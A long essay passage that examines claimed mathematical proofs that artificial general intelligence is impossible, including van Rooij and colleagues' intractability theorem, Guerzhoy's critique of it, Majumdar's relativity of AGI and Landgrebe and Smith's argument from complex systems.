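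A critic would therefore need something like the proof about fractions, based on a property that every statistical learning system must have. By definition, these systems get their parameters from data or feedback, and any real one has finite data, time and computing power. An argument based on those facts could apply to future methods as well as present ones. It would not be enough to point to a feature of today's language models, such as parameters that stay fixed after training, because a later system might learn continuously.

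The property a critic cites against statistical learning must also be one that people lack. Brains have finite experience and finite time too, so if those limits alone ruled out general intelligence, people would not have it. The critic has to find another difference, one that separates how brains acquire their abilities from every possible way of fitting parameters. This is difficult, but three published papers claim to have done something close to it. The following sections examine them.

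### What an impossibility theorem rules out

Even a valid proof may not settle the matter, as the history of physics shows. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that nobody could complete quantum mechanics with "hidden variables", extra facts about particles beyond those in the theory. Dardashti (2021) traces the proof's later reception in *No-Go Theorems*. In 1935 Grete Hermann objected that one of its assumptions was equivalent to its conclusion. Two physicists who did not know of her objection called the proof "rather decisive" in 1963. John Bell criticised it in 1966 and later described it as "not merely false but foolish". In 2010 Jeffrey Bub argued that Bell had misunderstood the proof and that it established something important.

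Dardashti's main example concerns symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of physics the same. Some act on space and time, such as moving a whole experiment a metre to the left. Others act on the kinds of particle, such as swapping protons and neutrons, which respond equally to the strong nuclear force. In the 1960s physicists hoped to combine the two types of symmetry in one structure where they would affect each other, partly to explain why protons and neutrons have slightly different masses. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated assumptions, the two types could be combined only if they did not affect each other, and most work on the idea stopped.

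Within seven years, three groups had joined them anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. They had not found a mistake in the proof. Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that a certain kind of algebra (a Lie algebra) represents symmetries, and the three groups used a more general kind that mathematicians had described in the 1950s. None of the groups was trying to get around the theorem, and their first papers did not mention it. (Whether nature uses supersymmetry is another question.)

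On Dardashti's account, such a theorem shows that a set of things cannot all be true together. The set includes the goal *G*, the physical assumptions *P*, well-supported background knowledge *B*, the framework *F* in which the theorist works and the mathematical structures *M* that represent the assumptions. At least one has to go:

not *G*, or not *P*, or not *B*, or not *F*, or not *M*

The theorem does not show which part is at fault. Physicists tend to give up the goal because it is the only part nobody has established, but the mathematics can be at fault instead, as in Coleman and Mandula's case.

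A theorem against AGI would state that, under certain assumptions, no statistical learning system can do everything people can do. The assumptions might include a definition of success, a limit on computing time and a claim about what the training data contain, and the mathematics might represent intelligence as a function from situations to actions. An optimist could accept every step of the proof and still reject one of the assumptions or the representation. She would then have to say which one she rejects and why, which is more useful than responding to an unsupported claim that AGI is impossible.

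Developers might also respond to an impossibility proof by changing their goal. The computer scientist Nancy Lynch, quoted in the blog post *what good are impossibility results*, observed in 1989 that most systems developers keep trying even after someone proves their aim impossible. She explained that they often have some flexibility in what they want, and did not put their persistence down to obstinacy. For instance, if a theorem ruled out a machine that never makes mistakes, few engineers would mind, since people make mistakes too.

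### Five sources of impossibility

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts more than forty results by the mechanism behind them. The table gives an example result for each mechanism and a way around that result.

| Mechanism | Example from the survey | What the example leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Deduction:** formal methods cannot provide complete certainty. | Rice's theorem: no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. | Settling the question for many particular programs |
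| **Indistinguishability:** different causes produce the same data. | Behaviour alone does not reveal both what someone wants and how they plan. | Telling them apart with extra assumptions |
| **Induction:** many models fit the same finite experience. | "No free lunch" theorems: averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well. | Learning well on problems that have structure |
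| **Trade-offs:** nobody can have every good thing at once. | Arrow's theorem: no voting rule meets a certain list of reasonable conditions. | Meeting most of them |
| **Intractability:** the resources needed grow too fast. | Shallow networks can need exponentially more parameters to match deep ones. | Using deep networks |

None of these results rules out AGI. Brcic and Yampolskiy assume that a computer could in principle produce intelligent behaviour, and most of the results concern what people could prove about such a machine or how well they could control it. The survey also marks several of the results as unproven or as depending on vague definitions.

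Many impossibility results limit people as well as machines, and a result that limits both equally cannot show that machines will fall short of people. Brcic and Yampolskiy discuss a proof that nobody can perfectly control a superior intelligence by explicit orders, and point out that it holds for any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even for self-control. The no-free-lunch theorems also apply to human learners. People can still learn because the world has regularities and their brains are suited to them.

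An argument from intractability looks most promising for critics, because it could imply that nobody can find a suitable system even if one exists. But a problem can be intractable in general and easy in the cases that matter. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* gives the example of proteins. Finding the best way to fold an arbitrary protein may be extremely hard, but living things only need proteins that reliably fold in a particular way. A critic therefore has to show that finding an AGI resembles the general problem more than the easy cases.

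### Checking that a system is general

Proving that AGI is possible also requires establishing a negative existence claim. One AGI would be enough, but to recognise it, someone would have to know that there is no task people can do that the system cannot. If nobody can prove a negative, as some optimists say, then nobody can prove that AGI is possible.

In practice, testers can draw tasks at random from a long list. If a system would fail 1 per cent of the list, it has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tasks in a row, but only a 5 per cent chance of passing 300. So 300 straight passes are good evidence that its failure rate on that list is below 1 per cent. They do not show that it can do every task on the list, because a failure rate of half a per cent on a list of 20,000 would still mean 100 failed tasks. They also show little about tasks that the list leaves out, such as jobs that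 take a year.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, formalizes this difficulty in a series of theorems. He treats AGI as a relation between a system, a family of tasks, a distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. One condition, breadth, requires the system to reach a set standard on all but a small share of tasks. The same system can then qualify under one distribution and fail under another, so Majumdar concludes that "this is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks.

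That seems right, but Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a system stop being AGI. Suppose the standard allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks and a system fails on 2 per cent. If new tasks that it always fails make up a share *x* of the total, its failure rate becomes 0.02(1 − *x*) + *x*, which exceeds 5 per cent only when *x* is more than about 3 per cent. An arbitrarily small change is enough only for a system already at the limit, and Majumdar's own theorem assumes a change larger than the permitted failure rate.

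Majumdar applies Rice's theorem to self-certification. Whether a system is AGI depends on its behaviour, and some systems qualify while others do not, so he concludes that no program can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. No system, including an AGI, can therefore contain such a program, and Majumdar infers that plans for an AI to improve itself repeatedly are "ill-posed" if they rely on it to certify its own generality.

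The proof rules out a procedure that is right about *all* systems, but a system needs much less than that to assess itself. Rice's theorem generalises Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet *are impossibility proofs possible* (2009) points out that people can easily see that many real programs stop, for instance because each loop runs a fixed number of times. It also describes Terminator, a Microsoft tool that has been good at finding programs that might run forever.

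Majumdar's budget creates another problem for the proof. Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run for any length of time. If every task ends within a fixed number of steps and the list of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run the system on all of them and count the failures. That might take longer than the age of the universe, but the obstacle would then be the time needed rather than Rice's theorem.

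A system also does not have to prove that it is general to be general. People cannot prove that they can do every task people do, but nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Majumdar accepts that a system could keep improving on the tasks it observes, which may be all its developers want from self-improvement.

He also calls AGI timelines "category errors" because there is no moment at which a system becomes general for every distribution of tasks. This is a fair complaint about someone who predicts AGI by 2030 without defining the term. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a definition that named the occupations, the share of tasks, the standard of performance and the maximum price. The definition left some details open, but it was specific enough that a forecast could turn out wrong.

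## The claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues demand a tractable method from anyone who calls AGI inevitable, and they claim to have proved that no such method can exist. They accept that some program would behave like a person, but they argue that nobody can find it by learning from data, because learning to handle situations as complex as those people deal with would take an astronomical amount of time or data. If they are right, AGI by statistical learning may be possible in principle but is not feasible.

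### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, of length *n* for the situation and *m* for the behaviour. Several behaviours can be appropriate in the same situation. Someone who is asked for the time may look at her watch or apologise for not having one, but she is unlikely to recite the alphabet. The set *B*(*s*) contains the behaviours people might show in situation *s*, and *B* contains all possible behaviours.

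Dr. Ingenia can sample as many records as she has time for from *D*, the distribution of human situations and behaviours. Her program may be a neural network or something more powerful, but it must fit in her *K* bits of storage. She can increase *K* by buying more storage.

The authors call her task AI-by-Learning. Given *K* and a way of sampling from *D*, she must find a program of at most *K* bits for an algorithm *A* that, with probability at least δ(*n*), satisfies

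Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*(*s*)] ≥ |*B*(*s*)| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that *A* behaves in a human-like way in a situation drawn from *D*. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, so *A* has to beat random guessing by ε(*n*).

Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they are non-negligible, which means at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed number *d* once *n* is large enough. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, only one is right, and situations have 10,000 digits. If ε and δ are both 1/*n*, Dr. Ingenia succeeds as long as one attempt in 10,000 gives her a program that is right 50.01 per cent of the time.

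The authors list five ways in which she is better off than a real engineer:

- She can sample at random and without bias.
- Her data contain no noise or errors.
- She may use any method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- She needs only a small chance of finding a program that is slightly better than guessing.
- Such a program definitely exists.

Real engineers mostly train their systems on text and pictures from the internet, with much of the context missing. "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that their task is at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's.

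### A problem with no known fast solution

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, the authors link it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. Someone draws pairs (*x*, *y*) from a distribution, where *x* has *n* digits and *y* is a single 0 or 1. She knows that one of two cases holds, and has to find out which:

**Perfect:** some fast program of at most *k* bits always gives the right *y* for *x*.

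**Chance:** no program of at most *k* bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)).

Here *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *n* is 10,000 and *c* is a half, the best program in the chance case beats a coin toss by less than one part in 10³⁰. Nobody knows a fast way to tell this case from one in which a program performs perfectly, despite the large difference between them.

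Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that the problem is NP-hard. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as drawing up a school timetable without clashes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast way of solving it would provide a fast way of solving everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such fast way exists, but no one has proved it. Hirahara's proof also uses random choices, so the assumption needed here is that even fast methods that make random choices cannot solve every problem in NP. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, implies the better-known conjecture P ≠ NP and is also unproven.

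### From a fast learner to a contradiction

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a tractable method for AI-by-Learning. The authors show how someone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, set *K* equal to *k*, and run the learning method on samples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples and count its right answers.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
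4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

With the numbers above, 50,000 runs have a better than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one successful program, and ten billion fresh samples are enough to distinguish 50.01 per cent from 50 per cent. The computation required is large, but it grows only as a fixed power of *n*, so the whole procedure is still tractable.

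In the perfect case, a good program exists, so some run will almost certainly find one that beats chance. In the chance case, no run can find one, because no program that fits in *k* bits is good enough. The procedure therefore nearly always gives the right answer. But if NP ⊄ BPP, no tractable procedure can do that, so Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

This reasoning works only if her method can learn from the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, and those samples are not records of human behaviour.

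### Two meanings of *D*

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of *D* changes during the argument. It starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but by the end it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, and the paper's appendix, which Guerzhoy quotes, requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". A method that could learn only human behaviour would satisfy Dr. Ingenia, but nobody could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

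Let *M* stand for any tractable learning method and *H* for the distribution of human behaviour. Under the complexity assumption, the proof establishes

∀*M* ∃*D*: *M* fails on *D*

while the authors' conclusion is

∀*M*: *M* fails on *H*

The distribution on which a particular method fails may be one that people would never produce. Guerzhoy adds that computer scientists already knew that some easily computed functions are not learnable, and cites a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant.

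Guerzhoy thinks human behaviour is highly structured, rather than so varied that it is almost arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and people seldom produce strings of words that break every rule of syntax. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and her colleagues treat it as significant that a fast program must be able to sample from the distribution *D*. But that condition still allows many distributions that have nothing to do with people. In one, the "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it.

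Guerzhoy also applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If "photograph" replaces "situation" and "label" replaces "behaviour", every step works as before, and the conclusion is that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. Labelling ImageNet is a narrow task, but the proof never uses the breadth of human behaviour. Another possible objection is that ImageNet's pictures are limited in size, whereas the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example that is easy at any size: telling whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same substitution would "prove" that this task is intractable too.

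The claim to have found a lower bound fails for the same reason. "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" makes Dr. Ingenia's task easier in five ways, but also makes it harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution a fast program can sample. A student can learn French in ten years, although no student could learn every possible code in that time, even with a perfect teacher.

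### Hard problems with easy cases

NP-hardness is a form of worst-case hardness. If the usual assumptions hold, no fast method solves *every* instance of an NP-hard problem, but many instances may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together.

Suppose a host sets three conditions for a dinner party: Ann or Ben must come, Carol must come if Ann does, and Carol must come if Ben does. If Carol stays at home, Ann and Ben must too, which breaks the first condition, so Carol has to come. Each condition offers two options ("if Ann comes, Carol must" amounts to "Ann stays away or Carol comes"), so ruling out one option forces the other. A computer can follow these chains of consequences quickly, even with thousands of guests. This easy kind of SAT is called 2-SAT. If each condition offers three options, ruling out one still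 leaves two, and the number of combinations to try can grow exponentially with the number of guests.

A proof that SAT is NP-hard therefore does not show that one host's list is hard, because the list may be a case of 2-SAT. Similarly, a proof that learning is hard in general does not show that human behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy adds that nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the easy cases either.

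*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on what AI or people can do. That seems too sweeping, since banks protect their customers' money with encryption that relies on problems that appear to be hard in nearly every instance. A critic of AGI would need a similar hardness result about human behaviour.

### Why the choice of method matters

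Guerzhoy also argues that a proof would have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in preference that led to a straight line in the kettle example. The no-free-lunch theorems show why a learner needs such a preference. Suppose an unknown rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are 16 such rules. A learner who has seen the answers for 00, 01 and 10 can exclude all but two of them, and those two disagree about 11. If all 16 rules were equally probable at the start, every method would have a 50% chance of predicting the answer for 11 correctly. With more inputs, the same is true of every input the learner has not seen.

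A method can beat chance only if some rules are more probable than others and the method favours the more probable ones. The network that learned ImageNet was convolutional, which means it looks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This suits photographs, because a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right, but it would be useless for a grid of random numbers.

The proof lets Dr. Ingenia use any method, and so any inductive bias, as the authors could point out in reply. But it requires that one method to work on every distribution, and no bias suits them all. A real engineer can choose a method that works well on human behaviour even if it works badly on everything else. Guerzhoy concedes that we may never find the right bias for AGI. He claims only that, to his knowledge, nobody has proved that finding it is mathematically impossible.

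Children give some reason to think that a suitable bias exists. They watch other people in many kinds of situations, and after some years they behave like people themselves. Evolution gives them a head start, but the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information. This suggests that human behaviour is a distribution that some learner can learn, though it does not show that engineers can find an equally good starting point.

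### The limit on the size of the program

The proof also depends heavily on *K*. Without this limit on program size, a large program might score well even in the chance case, and the test would no longer distinguish the two cases.

Hirahara's hard cases show how much this matters. They use a simple kind of rule, in which only certain positions in *x* count, and *y* is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. Suppose *x* has three digits, and the samples 001, 011 and 110 all give 1. The first sample shows that the third position counts. The second shows that the middle position doesn't, since otherwise two counted positions would contain a 1 and *y* would be 0. The 1s in the last sample are in the first two positions, so the first position must count. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving sets of linear equations, quickly finds which positions count for strings of any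 length.

Hirahara remarks that finding a rule that fits the data is therefore easy. The hard part is deciding whether a shorter program could do the same job. Similarly, anyone can copy out a list of a million digits, but it may be very hard to discover that a short formula generates them.

Such a rule takes only about *n* bits to write down, one for each position. If *K* is slightly larger than *n*, Dr. Ingenia can use elimination to learn these supposedly hard distributions almost perfectly. Real developers can use much larger programs. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but its input was limited to about 2,000 tokens, which take roughly 30,000 bits to encode. At that length, Hirahara's cases would be hard only if the program had to be smaller than about four kilobytes.

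Critics of AGI could repair this part of the argument with stronger assumptions. Hirahara notes that assumptions from cryptography already imply that some functions are unlearnable, even without a tight limit on program size. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Kabanets, Goldberg and Juvekar, 2026) also proves hardness results for learning under additional assumptions. Assuming only that NP problems are hard in the worst case may not be enough, because Hirahara and Nanashima show that if NP problems are easy on average, several kinds of learning become possible even in the worst case. Since most experts trust the cryptographic assumptions, the size limit is a smaller problem for the proof than the switch from human behaviour to arbitrary distributions, which those assumptions do not fix.

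### Replies and later criticism

Van Rooij and her colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy, but Van Rooij has given a more cautious version of the theorem. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on one of her talks, described the theorem as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That qualification makes it much easier to accept. But engineers always make additional assumptions when they choose a method, so this version leaves open whether some of those assumptions would make the task tractable.

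Guerzhoy's critique was due to appear in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that sceptics who assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question. He reasons that the Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with language, so if producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially improbable happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence.

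A simpler response is to deny that producing such creatures is intractable. The argument is also weaker against the Ingenia theorem than it looks. Dr. Ingenia has to match an existing record of human behaviour, whereas evolution did not, because whatever its products did became human behaviour. The argument works better against the claim that no feasible process could produce general intelligence of any kind.

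### Whether existing systems only seem human-like

Van Rooij and colleagues know that many people find today's AI systems impressively human. They call such systems "decoys" and argue that anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They cite cases where stricter tests revealed large differences from people, and others where a sudden new ability turned out to depend on how researchers measured it.

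If the proof worked, it would be reasonable to suspect that every successful test was too lenient. A physicist shown a perpetual motion machine would look for a hidden battery, however well the demonstration went. But physicists have good reason to think that the laws of thermodynamics apply to the machine, whereas nobody has shown that the Ingenia theorem applies to human behaviour. Until someone does, anyone who dismisses every successful test as too lenient is assuming what they need to prove.

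The theorem's standard is so low, only slightly better than blind guessing, that the paper's claim that existing systems fail to reach it is hard to defend. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word replies. Even if a billion billion of them were appropriate answers to some question, a blind guess would succeed only once in about 10²⁹ attempts. A chatbot that gave a sensible reply once in a hundred attempts would easily beat that, and chatbots do far better in ordinary conversation. A defender of the paper could reply that the failures will appear in more complex situations, since the theorem concerns large values of *n*. That may happen, but it is a prediction about future tests and doesn't describe how today's systems perform.

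They also say that AI systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but these can still be a tiny fraction of all situations. If situations are described by 100 binary digits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and a system that was wrong in only one in a million would be wrong in more than 10²⁴.

Part of the paper's complaint does not depend on the theorem. The paper mainly warns that psychologists will treat AI systems as models of the human mind or use them in place of human participants, and that they could be badly misled if a system makes very different mistakes from people. But a system could be AGI without making the same mistakes as people.

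### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks a valid proof would first need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would then have to show that learning that particular distribution of behaviour is at least as hard as some problem with no fast solution, whatever inductive bias the learner has.

He considers one way of doing this. People can follow algorithms, so the record of human behaviour might include the results of procedures that no fast learner can work out from examples, such as encryption. But people can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they would do long calculations on paper. The procedure may be easy to learn if the record includes what they wrote down. Leaving that out makes the task artificial, like predicting messages in a code whose key is secret. People may also carry out only algorithms that somebody has already published as computer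 code, or ones close to them, and a learner could find that code in its training data.

Anyone who takes this route would therefore have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is interesting in its own right. Messages in a secret code would not be enough to rule out AGI, because people can't predict them without the key either.

Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and he doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable. He also doesn't claim that their proof can be repaired. He thinks that if anyone ever builds a system with human-level language, they will probably demonstrate it before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

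## The argument that intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program exists but deny that anyone can find it in time. Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers run mathematical models and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, so more time or a faster computer would not help.

In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith's *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* argued that nobody could extend machine learning to handle human dialogue in full generality. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) applied the argument to intelligence as a whole. Landgrebe and Smith published a second edition in 2025 and restated the argument in a paper in October 2026.

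### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call something a logic system if equations predict its behaviour almost exactly, as they do for a steam engine or the planets going round the sun. A complex system is more like the weather, a stock market or a living body. New parts appear in it and old ones vanish, it draws energy from outside, and a tiny difference at the start can become a large one later. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

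1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, and people use it in surroundings full of other complex systems.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, so a record of what they have done is not a fair sample of what they will do.
3. A learning method is reliable only if the cases it meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data.
4. So no learning method can produce an adequate model of intelligence, and nobody can write one by hand either.

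Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, argue that no collection of recorded journeys can represent everything a self-driving car might meet in downtown San Francisco. In their example, a flock of birds may fly low over the road just as a child runs after a ball, or a confused pedestrian may stumble across in thick fog.

### A gamble that most people lose

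A process is ergodic if the average over one very long history equals the average across all possible histories. For a quantity *X* that changes over time, this means

lim (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]  as *T* → ∞

where the left side is the average over time and the right side is the expected value. Landgrebe and Smith use a bottle of still water as an everyday example. Over a long enough time, each particle spends half its time in the left half of the bottle, and at any moment about half the particles are there.

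For a process that is not ergodic, they borrow a gamble from Ole Peters, who introduced the idea with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, according to *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* (2024). In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The expected factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original stake. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, for each round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

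Suppose everyone starts with £100. After two rounds there are four equally likely results: £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, although three of the four results are losses. After a hundred rounds, the average is about £13,000 because a few players have won enormous sums, but the typical player has about 50 pence left and only about one in seven is ahead.

The gamble shows that an average across many people can badly mislead someone who has only one life, but it does not show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out the two multipliers and their chances, and from those the typical loss. A different quantity in the same process is also ergodic. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) points out that, in gambles of this kind, the change in the logarithm of wealth, averaged over a long time, settles on its expected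 value.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regular patterns. They may be right about the brain, but their answer implies that non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model, so they need some further reason.

### Errors in training and errors in use

Their third step relies on the difference between two kinds of error. Training a model *f* on *n* examples means making its average error on them small:

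training error = (1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

where ℓ measures how far the model's answer for *x* is from the right answer *y*. The user cares about the error in use, which is the expected value of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over the cases that the model will meet later.

If the later cases come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, a good test result is strong evidence that the system will also do well on them. Suppose a grower trains a camera system to reject unripe tomatoes, and it gets 2 per cent wrong on 10,000 tomatoes she kept out of the training. Its error rate on the rest of that harvest will almost certainly be between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent.

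The next year she also plants a variety that is yellow when ripe. The earlier test result contains no information about yellow tomatoes. If they make up 10 per cent of the harvest, and the system does as well as before on the others, its total error could be anything from 1.8 per cent, if it judges every yellow tomato correctly, to 11.8 per cent, if it gets them all wrong. Such a change in the data is called distribution shift, and it removes the guarantee that error in use will stay close to error in training.

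Landgrebe and Smith move directly from non-ergodicity to distribution shift, but a process can be non-ergodic without its distribution shifting. Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. The process is not ergodic, because the long-run share of heads will be either 90 or 10 per cent, while the average across the two coins is 50 per cent. Yet twenty tosses will almost always show which coin was drawn, and its chance of landing heads stays the same afterwards.

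This gap is easy to repair. The argument could leave out ergodicity and start from distribution shift, because people's surroundings do change in ways that training data don't capture.

### Losing a guarantee

The bigger difficulty is that a model can still succeed after losing its guarantee of success. The tomato system might still have judged every yellow tomato correctly. In the kettle example, the straight line predicted well at two litres, outside the range of the timings, because heating more water takes proportionately more time there too. A model can keep working when its surroundings change if it has learned a pattern that stays the same.

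The 2021 paper makes the stronger claim that a non-ergodic process has no distribution to sample from, so that samples are never representative. But in the same paper Landgrebe and Smith accept that complex systems contain many patterns that people can model, such as cycles of breathing, sleeping and hunting. The argument therefore depends on whether the patterns a machine can learn are enough for general intelligence. Driverless taxis have since begun to carry paying passengers in San Francisco. They show that a machine can manage in traffic without a complete sample of what might happen there, but they don't refute a claim about general intelligence, because they do only one job.

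Another argument is that any model has a fixed list of variables, while a complex system keeps producing new kinds of things that the list leaves out. This is a problem for an economist whose equations have no term for an industry that does not exist yet, but it is less of a problem for a system that takes in pictures or text. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, but it can photograph things invented after it was made. A network that processes the photographs may not respond appropriately to those things, but the fixed list of variables would not prevent it from doing so.

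A learning system can also keep learning. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a computer can at best partially emulate the mind, as a forecast emulates the weather. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given street a month from now, so they take new measurements and run the forecast again several times a day. A machine that acts in a changing world could do the same, and would rarely need to predict the distant future accurately.

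### What people have that machines lack

People face distribution shift too. A nurse who moves to a new country meets patients, rules and customs that her training didn't cover, and she usually manages. So Landgrebe and Smith, like any critic who relies on a limit that people share, have to identify what people have that no learning system could acquire.

They offer two answers. One is that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. The other is practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness and guides most of what people do. They say no training data for it could ever be available. Both answers rest on the view that a brain is a complex system, whereas a computer is a logic system whatever program it runs.

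The first answer describes an ability without explaining it. Critics agree that people can handle new situations, but ask why a machine could not. "Without any preparation" also seems too strong, since the nurse had years of practice with other patients and a brain already prepared by evolution.

Today's training data does have the gap described in the second answer, because hardly anyone can write down how to keep their balance. But a child learning to ride a bicycle gets her data by wobbling and falling off. A robot with motors and sensors could collect data the same way, although it might have to fall far more often than a child does.

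In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) doubts that people cope with complex systems such as hurricanes and stock market crashes as well as the argument needs them to. People do not cope with a hurricane as well as someone with an adequate model of it would, and their best tools for dealing with hurricanes are computer models. They cope only in the sense that they get by with rough and often mistaken approximations, and a computer might get by in that way too. In a longer paper, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024), he describes someone who cannot know next month's weather and so packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella.

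Simon also questions whether computers must be logic systems in the relevant sense. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells switches on and off according to a few fixed rules, and the patterns can become so intricate that the only way to find out what happens is to run the program. The training of a neural network has some of the same features. The parameters keep changing, small differences can lead to different solutions, and the parameters can get stuck in one region and never reach the rest, which makes the process non-ergodic. These features don't make a network intelligent, but they do show that complexity is not unique to living things.

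### Whether a machine needs a complete model

The book says that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. That prospect looks remote. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) points out that researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny roundworm and still cannot model its behaviour. But the reviewer adds that a brain does much more than produce intelligence, so it is unclear how much of it a machine would have to copy.

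The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, rejects the requirement. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes between getting the same results as a person and getting them in the same way, and he thinks AGI needs only to get the same results. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that "we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

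Simon argues, much as Turing did about the differential analyser, that a machine need not match one particular brain. Meteorologists cannot say exactly where a real hurricane will come ashore next week, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. He also compares AGI to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing and so sounded different, but still made music.

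Rapaport adds that every model leaves things out, including people's mental models, and that a mind that tried to take in everything would never act. He accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding perfection. He quotes them as saying that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, though human drivers have never had it.

That charge is not entirely fair, because the definition in Landgrebe and Smith's book, which Simon quotes, allows an adequate model to be only approximate, as long as its errors do not matter for the purpose. But this definition makes their conclusion harder to reach. The purpose here is to do what people can do, and people misjudge strangers, miss jokes and crash cars. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every learnable model makes errors too serious even for that standard, and the impossibility of predicting a complex system exactly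 does not show this.

### What kind of impossibility it is

Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is mathematically impossible, and compare this to Turing's proof about programs that may never stop. Rapaport objects that they give no such proof. In his view, they show at most that nobody knows how to model complex systems fully with existing mathematics, and then conclude that nobody ever could. Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that leaders in the field have ruled out the kind that AGI would need. The leaders they cite are the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, whose opinions are credible but don't amount to a mathematical proof.

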